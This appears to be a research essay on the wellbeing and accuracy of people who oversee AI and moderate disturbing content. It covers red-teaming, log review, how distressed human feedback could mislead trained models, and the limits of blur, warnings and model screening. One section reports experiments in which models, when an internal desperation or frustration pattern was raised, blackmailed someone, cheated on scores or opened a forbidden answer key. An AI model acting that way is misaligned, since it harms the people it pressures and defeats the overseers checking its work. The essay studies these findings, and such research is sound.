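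Distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people would end such a session more distressed than they began. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 of the 20 wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others from biased AI.

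Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from doing hard work under observation. They also turned away seven applicants with possible trauma symptoms, who might have reacted worse. The participants were attacking their own group, which a professional red-teamer may do only occasionally.

### People who read logs

Some companies have people read conversations that an automated check has flagged. A reviewer might need to decide whether a user who described a killing was planning one, writing a thriller or asking for help. An agent's log, which records a model's actions, is more likely to contain commands and files, so its reader would usually look for deception or forbidden actions rather than gore. Researchers don't appear to have studied the mental health of either group of readers.

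Police investigators who read suspects' chat logs do a similar job. In *Walk A Mile In Their Shoes*, Gullon-Scott explains that they must read every message because any of them could contain evidence of grooming or a planned assault. Software can blur images, but investigators still have to read the messages to understand them. He writes that many investigators find the chats more intrusive than the images because the chats reveal how an offender thinks. The paper is an essay rather than a survey. Because its subject is child abuse, most AI logs are probably easier to read, though users can also describe real plans to a chatbot.

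### Offenders' prompts and children who may not exist

These investigators now also have to assess, as evidence, the prompts that offenders write to create abuse images with image generators. The prompts specify the child's age, the acts, the setting and even the facial expressions. One investigator told Gullon-Scott that the prompts could be more disgusting than the pictures.

It is less clear how investigators as a group react to generated material. In the detailed results of Gullon-Scott's survey, 60% of those who answered found AI-generated CSAM slightly more distressing than real CSAM, and another 22% rated the two about the same. This conflicts with the summary, which gives 60% as the share who found it at least as distressing. Some investigators found generated images easier because no child had been hurt, although offenders usually mix them with real ones.

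Many investigators worry about having to decide whether a pictured child is real, but half of those surveyed said uncertainty about AI images caused them no anxiety. One investigator dreaded having to defend a classification in court without being certain of it. Another expected many more images that aren't in the British police database, and said an analyst would have to look at each one.

AI companies' own testers can encounter similar material. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that the job involved generating and sorting content about child endangerment.

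### How the work differs from moderation

| Job | Published figures on volume | Contact with the source | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 100 to 1,000 items a day | Views what users post | Does this break the platform's rules? |
| Labeling | From 50 memes a day to 1,000 cases a shift | Views collected material | Which category or score fits? |
| Rating | None found | Reads a model's answers | Which answer is better? |
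| Red-teaming | Median of 15 hours a week | Provokes the material | Did the model misbehave, and how badly? |
| Log review | None found | Reads other people's exchanges, or an agent's actions | What was the user or agent trying to do? |

Red-teamers probably see fewer items than moderators but spend longer on each. Participants in the Korean experiment averaged about 27 exchanges with a chatbot in 45 minutes. A moderator who spends 15 seconds on each video would watch 180 in that time. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, red-teamers worked with content for a median of 1.5 hours at a stretch, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. The survey included only nine red-teamers, so this comparison is rough.

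The extra time could help a red-teamer judge carefully, but it also gives the material longer to affect them. Red-teamers may also have a stake in the judgment. In the Korean experiment, participants rated the harm in conversations they had provoked themselves. Someone who has worked hard to make a model misbehave may be too quick to count the result as a success, even if they feel calm.

Moderators usually apply a written policy, whereas a red-teamer may be looking for a kind of harm that no written rule covers. One theory of jurors' decisions holds that emotion has more influence when a judgment is open-ended. If this also applies to AI oversight, red-teamers and log reviewers could be more easily swayed than moderators who handle clear violations, though nobody seems to have tested this.

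### What models leave to people

There appears to be no published estimate of how much oversight work models now do, but individual projects give some idea. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), models checked videos for 13 kinds of harm. Two people in each country still spent about five days each labeling a sample to provide reference answers, and the researchers warned them that the videos could be distressing.

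*Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as models take over routine labeling, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive cases. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 items are disturbing, and a model labels 900 items, including only ten of the disturbing ones. People then label the other 100, of which 40 are disturbing. A labeler who still handles 1,000 items a week would see 400 disturbing ones instead of 50. Automation can therefore reduce the total disturbing material people see while making the job worse for the remaining labelers.

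Using a model can also give workers new decisions to make. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about asking a model four times which of 100 terms were sexual, and wondered how to reconcile the results if they differed.

Red-teaming has been harder to automate. Pendse and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it still depended largely on people, because the possible harms vary so much with context. Models have improved since then, so people may write fewer of the attacks today.

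### What companies provide

According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when describing its work with outside red-teamers. Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers about their wellbeing, and they reported feeling positive about the work. But a company's description of good practice doesn't show how many workers benefit from it.

All 67 people in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee found therapy at work useless because it excluded problems from outside the job. These workers were probably better supported than most, because Zhang and colleagues recruited through technology companies and their contractors, and 78% of the sample were full-time employees.

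People on looser contracts often get less support. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks online, are less likely to have a human resources department or mental health services. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteer red-teamers get only the support that organizers choose to offer. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that Kenyan labelers look at horrific content for hours with little mental health support. Their Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better services and pay, and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

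Abdelkadir and colleagues report that African moderators have taken legal action against platforms and outsourcing companies over their treatment. In October 2026, a privacy group filed five complaints with authorities in Europe against Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI for Scale AI. The complaints concern surveillance of the workers rather than disturbing content, and Scale AI rejects them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

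### Are distressed reviewers less accurate?

The Korean experiment comes closest to testing whether distress makes people less accurate, because it recorded both distress and judgments of harm. But Kim and colleagues didn't compare those judgments with agreed answers, so they can't show whether accuracy fell. One participant began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. A red-teamer who half believes an insult might rate it as less harmful, which would mean that their threshold for calling something harmful had risen.

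The other direct evidence is one worker's remark to Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a person's judgment. The worker didn't say in which direction, and nobody checked the remark against the worker's decisions.

*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) shows why existing records may not settle whether distressing content impairs judgment. Toxic comments distressed the project's labelers and reduced the time they were willing to work. The researchers also measured the labelers' agreement every week. But the more toxic batches contained fewer examples of qualities such as compassion, so agreement could change because the comments were different, even if the labelers' judgment stayed the same.

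Fatigue could also be mistaken for distress. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts. Over successive batches, they agreed with each other less, and their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Both changes are more likely to have come from boredom than from distress at the texts.

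A company could separate the effect of disturbing material from that of fatigue by having red-teamers rate a fixed set of old conversations, with agreed answers, before and after a session. Half the red-teamers would spend the session provoking abuse and the other half provoking harmless mistakes, such as arithmetic errors. Both groups would get tired, so a larger drop in accuracy among those who provoked abuse would suggest that the material itself impaired their judgment.

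## What would distressed answers do to a system built from human answers?

A moderator's mistake usually affects one post, but a model trained on people's answers may repeat a mistake whenever a similar question comes up. Paul Christiano argues that any way of consulting human judgment will give surprisingly bad results on some inputs, perhaps because of a trick, a threat or a faulty interface. He draws on experience in computer security, where complicated systems usually turn out to have many weaknesses. A model trained to imitate people well would also reproduce their bad answers.

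In one of Christiano's examples, a person considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might "freak out and give an irrational answer". The answer would rest on intuitions that people can't break down into steps, so a colleague checking it might find no reasoning to inspect. Christiano presents the reaction as a possibility rather than a case he has seen, and experiments on existential ideas suggest that most readers would cope.

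A distressing question could come up in ordinary work, such as when a user asks about the ethics of simulated minds. A system could also arrive at one by search, without anyone intending to upset people. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, training also favors answers that win approval because people misjudge them.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include none that made a careful, well-briefed person stop cooperating. At his rough estimate of 200,000 questions a year, one person would need 500 years to read them all. But a large AI system could handle that many quickly, and training can select for unusual ones. Questions that only make people less accurate are also presumably much more common than ones that make them stop cooperating.

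### Nine reviewers and one upsetting question

Christiano separates random lapses from failures that affect every copy of a person. One copy may misread a question or have a strange impulse, but the others are unlikely to do so at the same time, so they can outvote it. Voting doesn't help if the question itself causes the failure, because a clever but wrong argument that convinces one copy will convince the others too.

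Suppose nine reviewers answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if at least five reviewers err. If each reviewer errs independently with probability p, the chance of this is the sum of C(9,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9−k) for k from 5 to 9, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of nine. When p is 10%, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If a question upsets all the reviewers enough to raise p to 60%, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time.

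| Each reviewer's error rate | Wrong majority among 9 | Wrong majority among 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | Almost never |
| 20% | 2% | Almost never |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |
| 60% | 73% | 98% |

Adding reviewers improves accuracy when each is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is wrong more than half the time. The 60% figure is invented, and laboratory evidence on stress gives little reason to expect such a large effect from ordinary disturbing material. A reviewer whose error rate doubles from 10% to 20% is badly impaired, but a panel of nine such reviewers would still be right 98% of the time.

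Voting changes which mistakes remain. Suppose one question in 1,000 is upsetting enough to raise every reviewer's error rate from 10% to 60%. These questions would account for 0.6% of a single reviewer's mistakes but about 45% of the panel's, because voting removes most of the mistakes on the other questions. A company that relied on voting could therefore have a very low overall error rate and still get most of the upsetting questions wrong.

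Distillation can have a similar effect. A model trained on many people's answers tends to learn the most common answer to each kind of question. It may learn to avoid random mistakes if they make up only 10% of the answers, but if 60% of the answers to some recognizable kind of question are wrong, a model that always gives the most likely answer could be wrong nearly every time.

### Different people and fresh copies

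Real reviewers react differently to distressing content, but this variation doesn't always make the majority answer more accurate. If the average error rate on a question is 60%, nine reviewers chosen at random will produce a wrong majority 73% of the time, even if some are badly shaken and others are calm, because each person chosen still has a 60% chance of being wrong.

Variation among people helps when most of them stay calm. Suppose a question upsets 30% of people so badly that they err 90% of the time, while everyone else errs 10% of the time. Nine people chosen at random and deciding by majority vote would reach the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and 101 people almost never would. Nine copies of one randomly chosen person would be wrong about 30% of the time, because the question has a 30% chance of upsetting that person, and adding more copies wouldn't help. This is a good reason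 to build such a system from many people rather than one, particularly if severe reactions are rare.

Disagreement among reviewers can also be a warning. At a 60% error rate, at least three of the nine reviewers would disagree with the majority about 74% of the time, compared with 5% on ordinary questions. A company could recheck these close votes, but most would be false alarms. If one question in 1,000 were upsetting, there would be about 70 close votes on ordinary questions for each one on an upsetting question.

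In HCH, a fresh copy with no memory of earlier questions can answer each new one. That copy has no intrusive memories of last week's footage, no raised cortisol from a video half an hour ago, and no shift in its standards from a morning of reviewing killings. Most of the harm that builds up in moderators would therefore not build up in the copies.

A fresh copy can still react to the question in front of it, and it can't get used to the material the way some police investigators do. Every copy would start in the same state as the original person, whether that person was new to such material, already desensitized, or traumatized.

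### Do models imitate distress too?

Developers can replace the people in an amplification tree with models that imitate them, so it matters whether upsetting text changes models' answers. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte et al., 2023), an early experiment, found that anxiety-inducing text raised models' scores on an anxiety questionnaire and increased biases such as racism and ageism on a standard test. The more anxiety-inducing the text was, the more the biases increased.

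In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-question anxiety survey. Before each question, they inserted a first-person account of a trauma, such as a car accident or a military ambush. On a scale from 20 to 80, the average score rose from 30.8 without a story to 67.8 with one. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the score was 44.4. The researchers used "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores and did not test whether GPT-4 became less accurate on other tasks.

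A language model can also produce such scores by predicting what usually follows a frightening story. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, showed the texts to three models from other developers and asked how a person who had read them would score. All three correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall. Schulz and Scheuber also found both changes when they repeated the experiment on four newer models, so the result is real, but it doesn't show whether the models had anything like anxiety. None of the 43 studies they audited ruled out prediction as the simpler explanation.

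That question matters less for oversight than for psychiatry, because a model that answers like a frightened person can make the same mistakes whatever the cause. How long the change lasts matters more. Schulz and Scheuber point out that starting a new conversation removes the effect of a story but not the effects of training, which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its responses. Distressed reviewers' answers could therefore have a lasting effect if developers trained a model on them, whereas the effect of one upsetting prompt would end with the conversation.

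### From anxious scores to wrong answers

Emotional text has a clearer effect on what models write than on how accurate they are. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* describes an experiment in which six models tended to complete sentences more negatively after researchers prompted them to simulate sadness. A more negative ending isn't a mistake, though. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested newer models on questions from patients with a bulging blood vessel in the brain. Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation in 30% of answers to patients who feared treatment, but only 4.5% of answers to those who feared the vessel would burst.

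Emotional wording in a prompt usually has little effect on a model's accuracy when the questions have agreed answers. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence expressing the user's emotion to questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. Accuracy usually changed little, even with stronger wording, but it varied more on social questions. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), angry additions lowered factual accuracy by only about 0.1%, and insecure ones had almost no effect. However, an angry sentence is much milder than a description of torture, and the questions themselves weren't upsetting, so a model that does well on these tests might still judge a disturbing argument badly.

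Prompting a model to act out an emotion can have large effects on its choices. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a small model told to simulate even mild fear never gambled, however good the odds. Its reasoning mentioned that the user wanted it to show fear, which suggests that it was following instructions. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, induced emotion less directly, by having models imagine an emotional scene without naming the emotion. The models then chose repeatedly from four decks of cards with different payoffs. On average, emotion had no significant effect, although anger made some models less sensitive to losses.

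### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories and extracted a pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in response to text that didn't name an emotion, such as a user's message that someone was breaking into their home. The researchers suggest that models learn such patterns because people's feelings often help predict what they will write next.

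The patterns affect what the model does. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern, the model blackmailed someone in 72% of runs of a test scenario, up from 22%, and its rate of cheating to get a better score rose from 5% to 70%. This shows that human emotion concepts can influence a model's decisions, but not that reading a disturbing text would have a comparable effect. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity and do not claim that the model feels anything.

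Without such interference, repeated failure seems to affect some models more than distressing content does. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B expressed strong negative emotion in more than 70% of long test conversations, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Jhaveri and colleagues ran their own experiments on a Gemma model. Repeatedly rejecting its answers to ordinary requests raised the frustration in its final reply by 4.25 points on a 10-point scale, while a conversation with a distressed user in crisis, which is closer to a reviewer's work, raised it by only 0.58.

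After seven rejections, the model also misbehaved in 65% of tests, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it more often opened an answer key it had been told not to read. It was no worse at correcting errors in arithmetic, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the change. These results come from one model. Training it on calm or neutral explanations of its own solutions made it less frustrated and less likely to misbehave.

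Asking a model how it feels is a poor way to look for such changes. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted a pattern associated with pain into the activity of several small models. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose, the models never called the state pain. A model can therefore fail to report a state that researchers deliberately created. Higher questionnaire scores after a sad story also don't necessarily reveal a hidden state.

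None of these experiments trained a model on the answers of distressed people, which would be the most direct test of Christiano's concern. Researchers could ask people to judge the same borderline items after either disturbing or neutral footage, then train several models on each set of answers, because two models can differ by chance. If the models trained on answers given after disturbing footage required stronger evidence than the others to label new items harmful, they would have learned the reviewers' raised threshold.

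## Do blurring, warnings, breaks and screening protect reviewers?

A shield is any procedure meant to reduce the effect of disturbing material on a reviewer, such as blurring an image or screening it with a model first. A good shield lowers distress without making the reviewer's answers less accurate, but researchers have mostly measured only distress. Blur that reviewers can remove looks the most promising on both measures, though the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment. Warnings and soothing pictures seem to help little. Automatic screening protects reviewers the most because they never see the items the model handles, but this also means they don't see its mistakes.

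### Blur that reviewers can lift

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had each person sort nine images. Three showed sex or nudity, three showed violence or gore, and three were harmless. One group saw the images unblurred, and two groups saw them with a medium or strong blur that they couldn't change. The other three groups started with a strong blur and each had a different way to remove it. One group could reduce the blur with a slider, another could click on small areas to reveal them permanently, and the third could hover the mouse over an area to reveal it briefly. Afterward, people said how they would feel if this were their job.

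| Interface | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Strong fixed blur made the work seem less draining, but people got far more images wrong. Hovering to unblur images gave about the same relief with no loss of accuracy, and people worked about as fast as they did without blur. Clicking to unblur them seemed more draining than no blur, perhaps because it took so many clicks to uncover enough of an image.

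The emotional benefit is less certain than the table suggests. Das and colleagues measured wellbeing in several ways, and most measures showed no reliable difference. Hovering lowered exhaustion and the slider raised positive mood, but no interface reduced negative mood. Judging by the percentages, fewer than 40 people rated each interface. They had spent about 14 minutes on the task, so they could only guess how they would feel at the end of a working day.

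The accuracy results have limits too. Das and colleagues left out ambiguous images, and a glimpse of blood may be enough to tell gore from a harmless picture. A moderator who has to find out why someone filmed a beating would need to unblur much more of the footage. The 4.5-point drop in accuracy with the slider could easily be due to chance, but if real, it would nearly double the error rate of a moderator who normally gets 5% of decisions wrong.

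Professional moderators have been less enthusiastic about blur. Das and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), who tested moderators on Google's review queues. After two weeks of unaltered images, 76 moderators spent two weeks with greyscale images and 37 with blurred ones. Greyscale raised positive mood, blur lowered it, and neither changed negative mood. The blur irritated moderators even though they could see the original by hovering the mouse over it. Uncovering hundreds of images a day may feel like extra work, even if uncovering nine feels like being in control.

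These moderators knew when the images changed, so they may have expected greyscale to help. The study compared each person's mood with their own mood during the first two weeks, so anything else that changed at work after that could also have affected the result.

### Why hiding part of an image may not help

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia ran the most thorough tests of fixed blur and greyscale. In two experiments, whose plans they published before collecting the data, people on Mechanical Turk acted as moderators. In the first, 309 people decided whether each of 32 images broke rules modeled on Facebook's. Most of the images were disturbing, and some showed dead bodies or torture. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the people to see the original images, a third to see them in greyscale and a third to see them blurred.

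Everyone rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

The task upset people, and neither blurring the images nor showing them in greyscale made it less upsetting. The negative mood results were about 20 times as likely if the image format made no difference as if it made one, and the anxiety results about 25 times as likely. People who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusions than people who saw the originals, with a 95% interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. Blurring may therefore have had no effect on intrusions or increased them, but it probably didn't reduce them much.

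In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as Facebook's moderators can. Only 16% chose greyscale and 14% chose blur. About half of those who chose the original images said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. People who chose greyscale or blur became just as anxious as the others and had about as many intrusions (8.8 in five minutes, compared with 9.2). They also found their intrusions somewhat more distressing.

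People who chose a protective measure may have been more easily upset to begin with, in which case it could have helped them and still left them no better off than everyone else. This explanation is less likely because blur and greyscale also didn't help in the first experiment, which assigned them at random.

Even so, about two-thirds of those who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, said that it had made the images less upsetting. A company that only asked its moderators whether they found such a tool helpful could easily conclude that it protected them.

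The Flinders researchers suspect that people imagine what they can't see. Someone looking at a blurred picture of a person asleep on the floor might imagine a corpse. People who saw blurred images in the first experiment rated their effort to imagine the details at 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and said the details they imagined were reasonably clear. A reviewer who did this could also raise a false alarm by reporting a death they had only imagined.

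The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The researchers asked the blur group about missing details and the greyscale group about missing colors, so the two groups' answers aren't comparable. They also didn't vary how much participants imagined. In the second experiment, people who saw the original images remembered them more vividly than people who saw altered ones, so imagination didn't fully make up for what was missing.

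Accuracy barely differed between formats. People in every group caught an average of between 13.4 and 13.7 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules. But the researchers had already excluded anyone who missed more than three of those 14 and, in the first experiment, anyone who misjudged one of eight harmless images. Anyone badly confused by blur would therefore have been missing from the results. The researchers had also adjusted the blur and replaced images until people in a pilot test could recognize them, which a company couldn't do with every new upload.

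These findings conflict with earlier ones less than they seem to. Das and colleagues also didn't find that fixed blur reliably improved mood. Their better results came from blur that people could adjust on each image, whereas the Flinders volunteers made one choice for the whole task. Having control over how images appear may matter more than having them hidden. A psychologist at Facebook made a similar argument in 2019, when the company let moderators blur videos and turn off the sound. The Google moderators had also seen both ordinary and altered images, so they could compare the two, while each Flinders volunteer saw only one format.

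### Imaginary glass

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on 202 people with a similar moderation task. Half of them imagined the glass and got three reminders during the task.

Imagining the glass did not reduce anxiety, improve mood or make intrusions less frequent. People who imagined it averaged 9.4 intrusions in five minutes, compared with 9.9 for the others. Their intrusions were less vivid (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.6), and they rated them as less unwanted and less intrusive. The title is therefore slightly too strong, although the intrusions weren't reliably less distressing.

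People who thought the glass had helped them became more anxious during the task than people who thought it hadn't. McDonough and colleagues suggest that sensitive people may have been especially keen to believe it helped. As with greyscale, a reviewer's opinion of a shield seems to be a poor guide to whether it works.

Imagining the glass also failed to make people feel farther from the images. People who did feel farther away tended to be less anxious, and McDonough and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which various distancing techniques reduced emotion by about half a standard deviation. Imagining the picture moving away might therefore work better than imagining glass. Doing so might help a reviewer concentrate on the rules, but it could also make an injury seem less serious. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because it measured distress rather than accuracy.

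### Warnings

Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*, found that warnings made people feel worse while they waited for the material and didn't soften their reactions to it. Warnings had no effect on educational outcomes, and they either made no difference to whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes six experiments by Sanson and colleagues that found warnings neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful.

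A warning could still be useful if the reviewer can decline the item or choose when to view it, but many moderators can't. Labels could also affect reviewers' answers. If a filter marks an ordinary video as graphic, the reviewer may look harder for violence and be more likely to think they have found it. If the filter misses a violent video, the reviewer may check it less carefully. No published study appears to have tested either effect in moderators.

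### Breaks, rotation and counseling

Cook and Cai ran an experiment on pleasant pictures with 387 people, nearly all of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. Participants got a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During each break, the screen showed a short message telling them to rest, either alone or with a picture of a baby animal or a beautiful landscape.

The pictures seemed to make people with more than two years' experience feel worse. Those who saw animals were 0.64 standard deviations more distressed than those who saw only the message, and those who saw landscapes were 0.77 standard deviations more so. Both groups were also more tired. The pictures made no reliable difference to less experienced people. Cook and Cai suggest that a kitten might remind a long-serving moderator of the innocence they are trying to protect.

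A possible simpler explanation is that the groups already differed before seeing any kittens. An error in the survey prevented proper random assignment, so people instead clicked on one of three numbered links, and Cook and Cai measured distress only at the end. Because everyone had breaks, the experiment also can't show whether breaks help. The posts had agreed answers, but the published results cover stress, fatigue and distress rather than accuracy.

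Companies can also limit how long people spend on disturbing material or rotate them through milder queues. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned moderators to different limits or rotations. In surveys, Spence and DeMarco found much more distress among moderators who saw disturbing content daily than among those who saw it weekly, while Gauthier and colleagues found that the number of hours a day mattered little. The spacing of exposure may therefore matter as well as the total.

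Suppose a team of ten needs two people's full-time work on its worst queue. If everyone spends a fifth of each day on it, all ten are exposed daily. If each person instead spends one full day a week on it, the team does the same work and nobody is exposed daily. The second schedule should be better if daily exposure causes the extra distress, but the surveys can't establish whether it does. A full day of the worst material might also be harder to bear than an hour or two.

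Rotating reviewers between queues could make their judgments less consistent, because a street fight may look milder after a day of killings than after a week of spam. Reviewers who switch queues also have to remember more rules. But rotation could keep a whole team from becoming desensitized to the same kind of material.

There is little direct evidence that counseling protects reviewers. McDonough and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Steiger and colleagues that followed moderators through a three-month resilience program. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress stayed about the same, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly. Comparing scores before and after the program can't show whether it prevented a larger decline or did nothing. Counseling also depends on trust, and some African moderators said that workplace counselors had shared their private conversations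 with managers. Poor workplace culture is also associated with depression, which may limit how much a counselor can help.

### Tetris after the footage

Some researchers have tried to reduce intrusions with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling blocks to fit them together. Intrusions are often visual, and the game may use the same mental resources needed to store or recall an image. The usual procedure begins with a reminder of the footage. In the version described in *A guided single session intervention to reduce intrusive memories of work-related trauma*, people then play for about 20 minutes and imagine rotating each block before placing it. *A summary review of the development of using a brief imagery-competing task* (2025) stresses that researchers don't expect Tetris alone to work.

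In three experiments, Lau-Zhu, Henson and Holmes (2019), in *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film*, showed people a distressing film and then reminders of it half an hour later. Some then played Tetris while others sat quietly. The players had fewer intrusive memories of the film but could recall it just as well when they tried. This matters for reviewers because a moderator may have to justify a decision and an investigator may have to testify about the evidence.

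Making intrusive memories less frequent doesn't necessarily make them less distressing. Badawi, Steel and Berle (2022), in *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress*, analyzed 107 people who watched a film and returned four hours later. Over the next week, those who had played Tetris rated the distress of their intrusions at 2.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for those who had sat in silence. An earlier paper on the same experiment had found that Tetris made intrusions less frequent.

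It is also unclear whether the game has to be visual. *Tetris and Word games lead to fewer intrusive memories* (Hagenaars, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) found that word games reduced intrusions too, even when people played them four days after the film. In *Comparing a new visuospatial intervention administered 3 days after a trauma film* (2025), another visual game reduced intrusions compared with no task. Perhaps any sufficiently demanding game would reduce intrusions.

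Evidence from real trauma is more limited. Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma*, describe the laboratory effects as strong but note that the only previous synthesis of randomized trials after real trauma found three trials and rated the evidence from all of them as low-certainty.

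Moderators would also have trouble fitting the procedure into a shift. Treating ten videos separately, at 20 minutes each, would take more than three hours. A moderator might instead use it only for the one or two images that keep coming back. Even if that worked, it might do little for the moderator's accuracy, since volunteers in the pooled trauma film experiments averaged only 5.5 intrusive memories over a week, including evenings and the weekend.

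### Letting a model look first

Automatic screening avoids these problems for every item people no longer have to see, but it tends to leave them the hardest cases. People may also have to label examples to train the model, and Das and colleagues cite labelers who had nightmares after working on ordinary news articles.

Screening can make a healthy reviewer look impaired. Suppose a reviewer gets 98% of easy items and 70% of hard ones right. On 900 easy items and 100 hard ones, the reviewer scores about 95%. If a screening model handles 850 of the easy items, the reviewer's score on the remaining 150 items falls to about 79%, even though they judge both kinds of item as well as before. A manager might blame the drop on distress, especially if the hard items are also more disturbing.

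The model's mistakes are harder to notice because nobody looks at most of its decisions. If it approves 9,000 items and nine of them are harmful, someone who checks 90 at random has a 91% chance of finding none of the nine. Checking more items would help, but it would also expose reviewers to some of the content that screening was supposed to spare them. Focusing on items the model classified with low confidence would find some mistakes with fewer checks, but would miss those it made with high confidence.

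A model can also describe an item in writing, so that the reviewer reads about a killing instead of watching it. Das and colleagues cite a report that Facebook moderators could judge some posts from the text alone. A summary also lets one reviewer consider the whole case, which isn't possible when several people each review part of an item.

A reviewer who relies on a model's summary doesn't know what it leaves out. For example, a platform might allow footage of a beating only as a bystander's evidence. The model might accurately report that three men beat another man in the street but omit a laugh from behind the camera, which suggests that a friend of the attackers was filming. The reviewer could ask about the sound, but might not think to.

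Written accounts aren't always easier to bear than images. Gullon-Scott reported that many police investigators found offenders' chats more intrusive than the images. A short summary might also leave people to imagine what it leaves out, as blurring seems to do.

Summaries pose a further problem when the reviewer's job is to check a model. If that model also writes the summary, it may make the same mistake twice. A model that fails to detect a veiled threat could include one in its answer to a user and then omit it from the summary. A different model would help only if it didn't have the same weakness.

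One compromise is to show the summary first and let the reviewer open the original whenever the summary doesn't settle the question. Reviewers would see disturbing material less often and could still look for a missing detail. But they would have no reason to open the original when a summary was wrong but seemed complete, so a company would still need people to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals.

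## Can splitting a question into small parts protect the people who answer it?

A written summary spares the reviewer from seeing the original, but whoever writes the summary still has to take in the whole item. Paul Christiano's proposal, meta-execution, tries to avoid having anyone read the whole item. Each person sees only a small part of the input, or an abstract reference to a part, and the system combines their replies. This might keep a rare and dangerous argument from affecting anyone. It is much less promising for the grim but common material that moderators see, and the few experiments on splitting questions suggest that it would reduce accuracy.

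### Rating a report that nobody reads

Suppose an overseer has to rate the severity of this report from 0 to 10: "Guards beat a prisoner until he stopped breathing, then sent the video to his mother." Meta-execution is a form of HCH, so copies of the overseer do the work. They communicate through messages that contain text and references, such as "item X". A copy who receives a reference can ask questions about what it stands for without looking at it.

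| Copy | What the copy sees | What the copy passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | "How severe is item X?" | A request to find out what happened in item X |
| Parser | References to a list of words | "Group A did action B to person C until event D, then sent object E to person F" |
| Word reader | "beat" | Yes, action B injures people |
| Phrase reader | "stopped breathing" | Yes, event D probably means death |
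| Phrase reader | "his mother" | Yes, person F is a close relative of person C |
| Rater | The parser's sentence and the answers | A rating of 9 |

The parser works out the structure of the sentence by asking the word readers questions, such as whether a word names an action. The rater learns that a group killed someone and sent something to a relative, which is unpleasant to know, but nobody has read the sentence itself.

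Handling every word this way would be very slow, so Christiano suggests working in rounds. One round splits a long message into sentences, and a later round splits the sentences into words. Each copy also has a limited budget of operations and must give some of it to any copy it asks for help.

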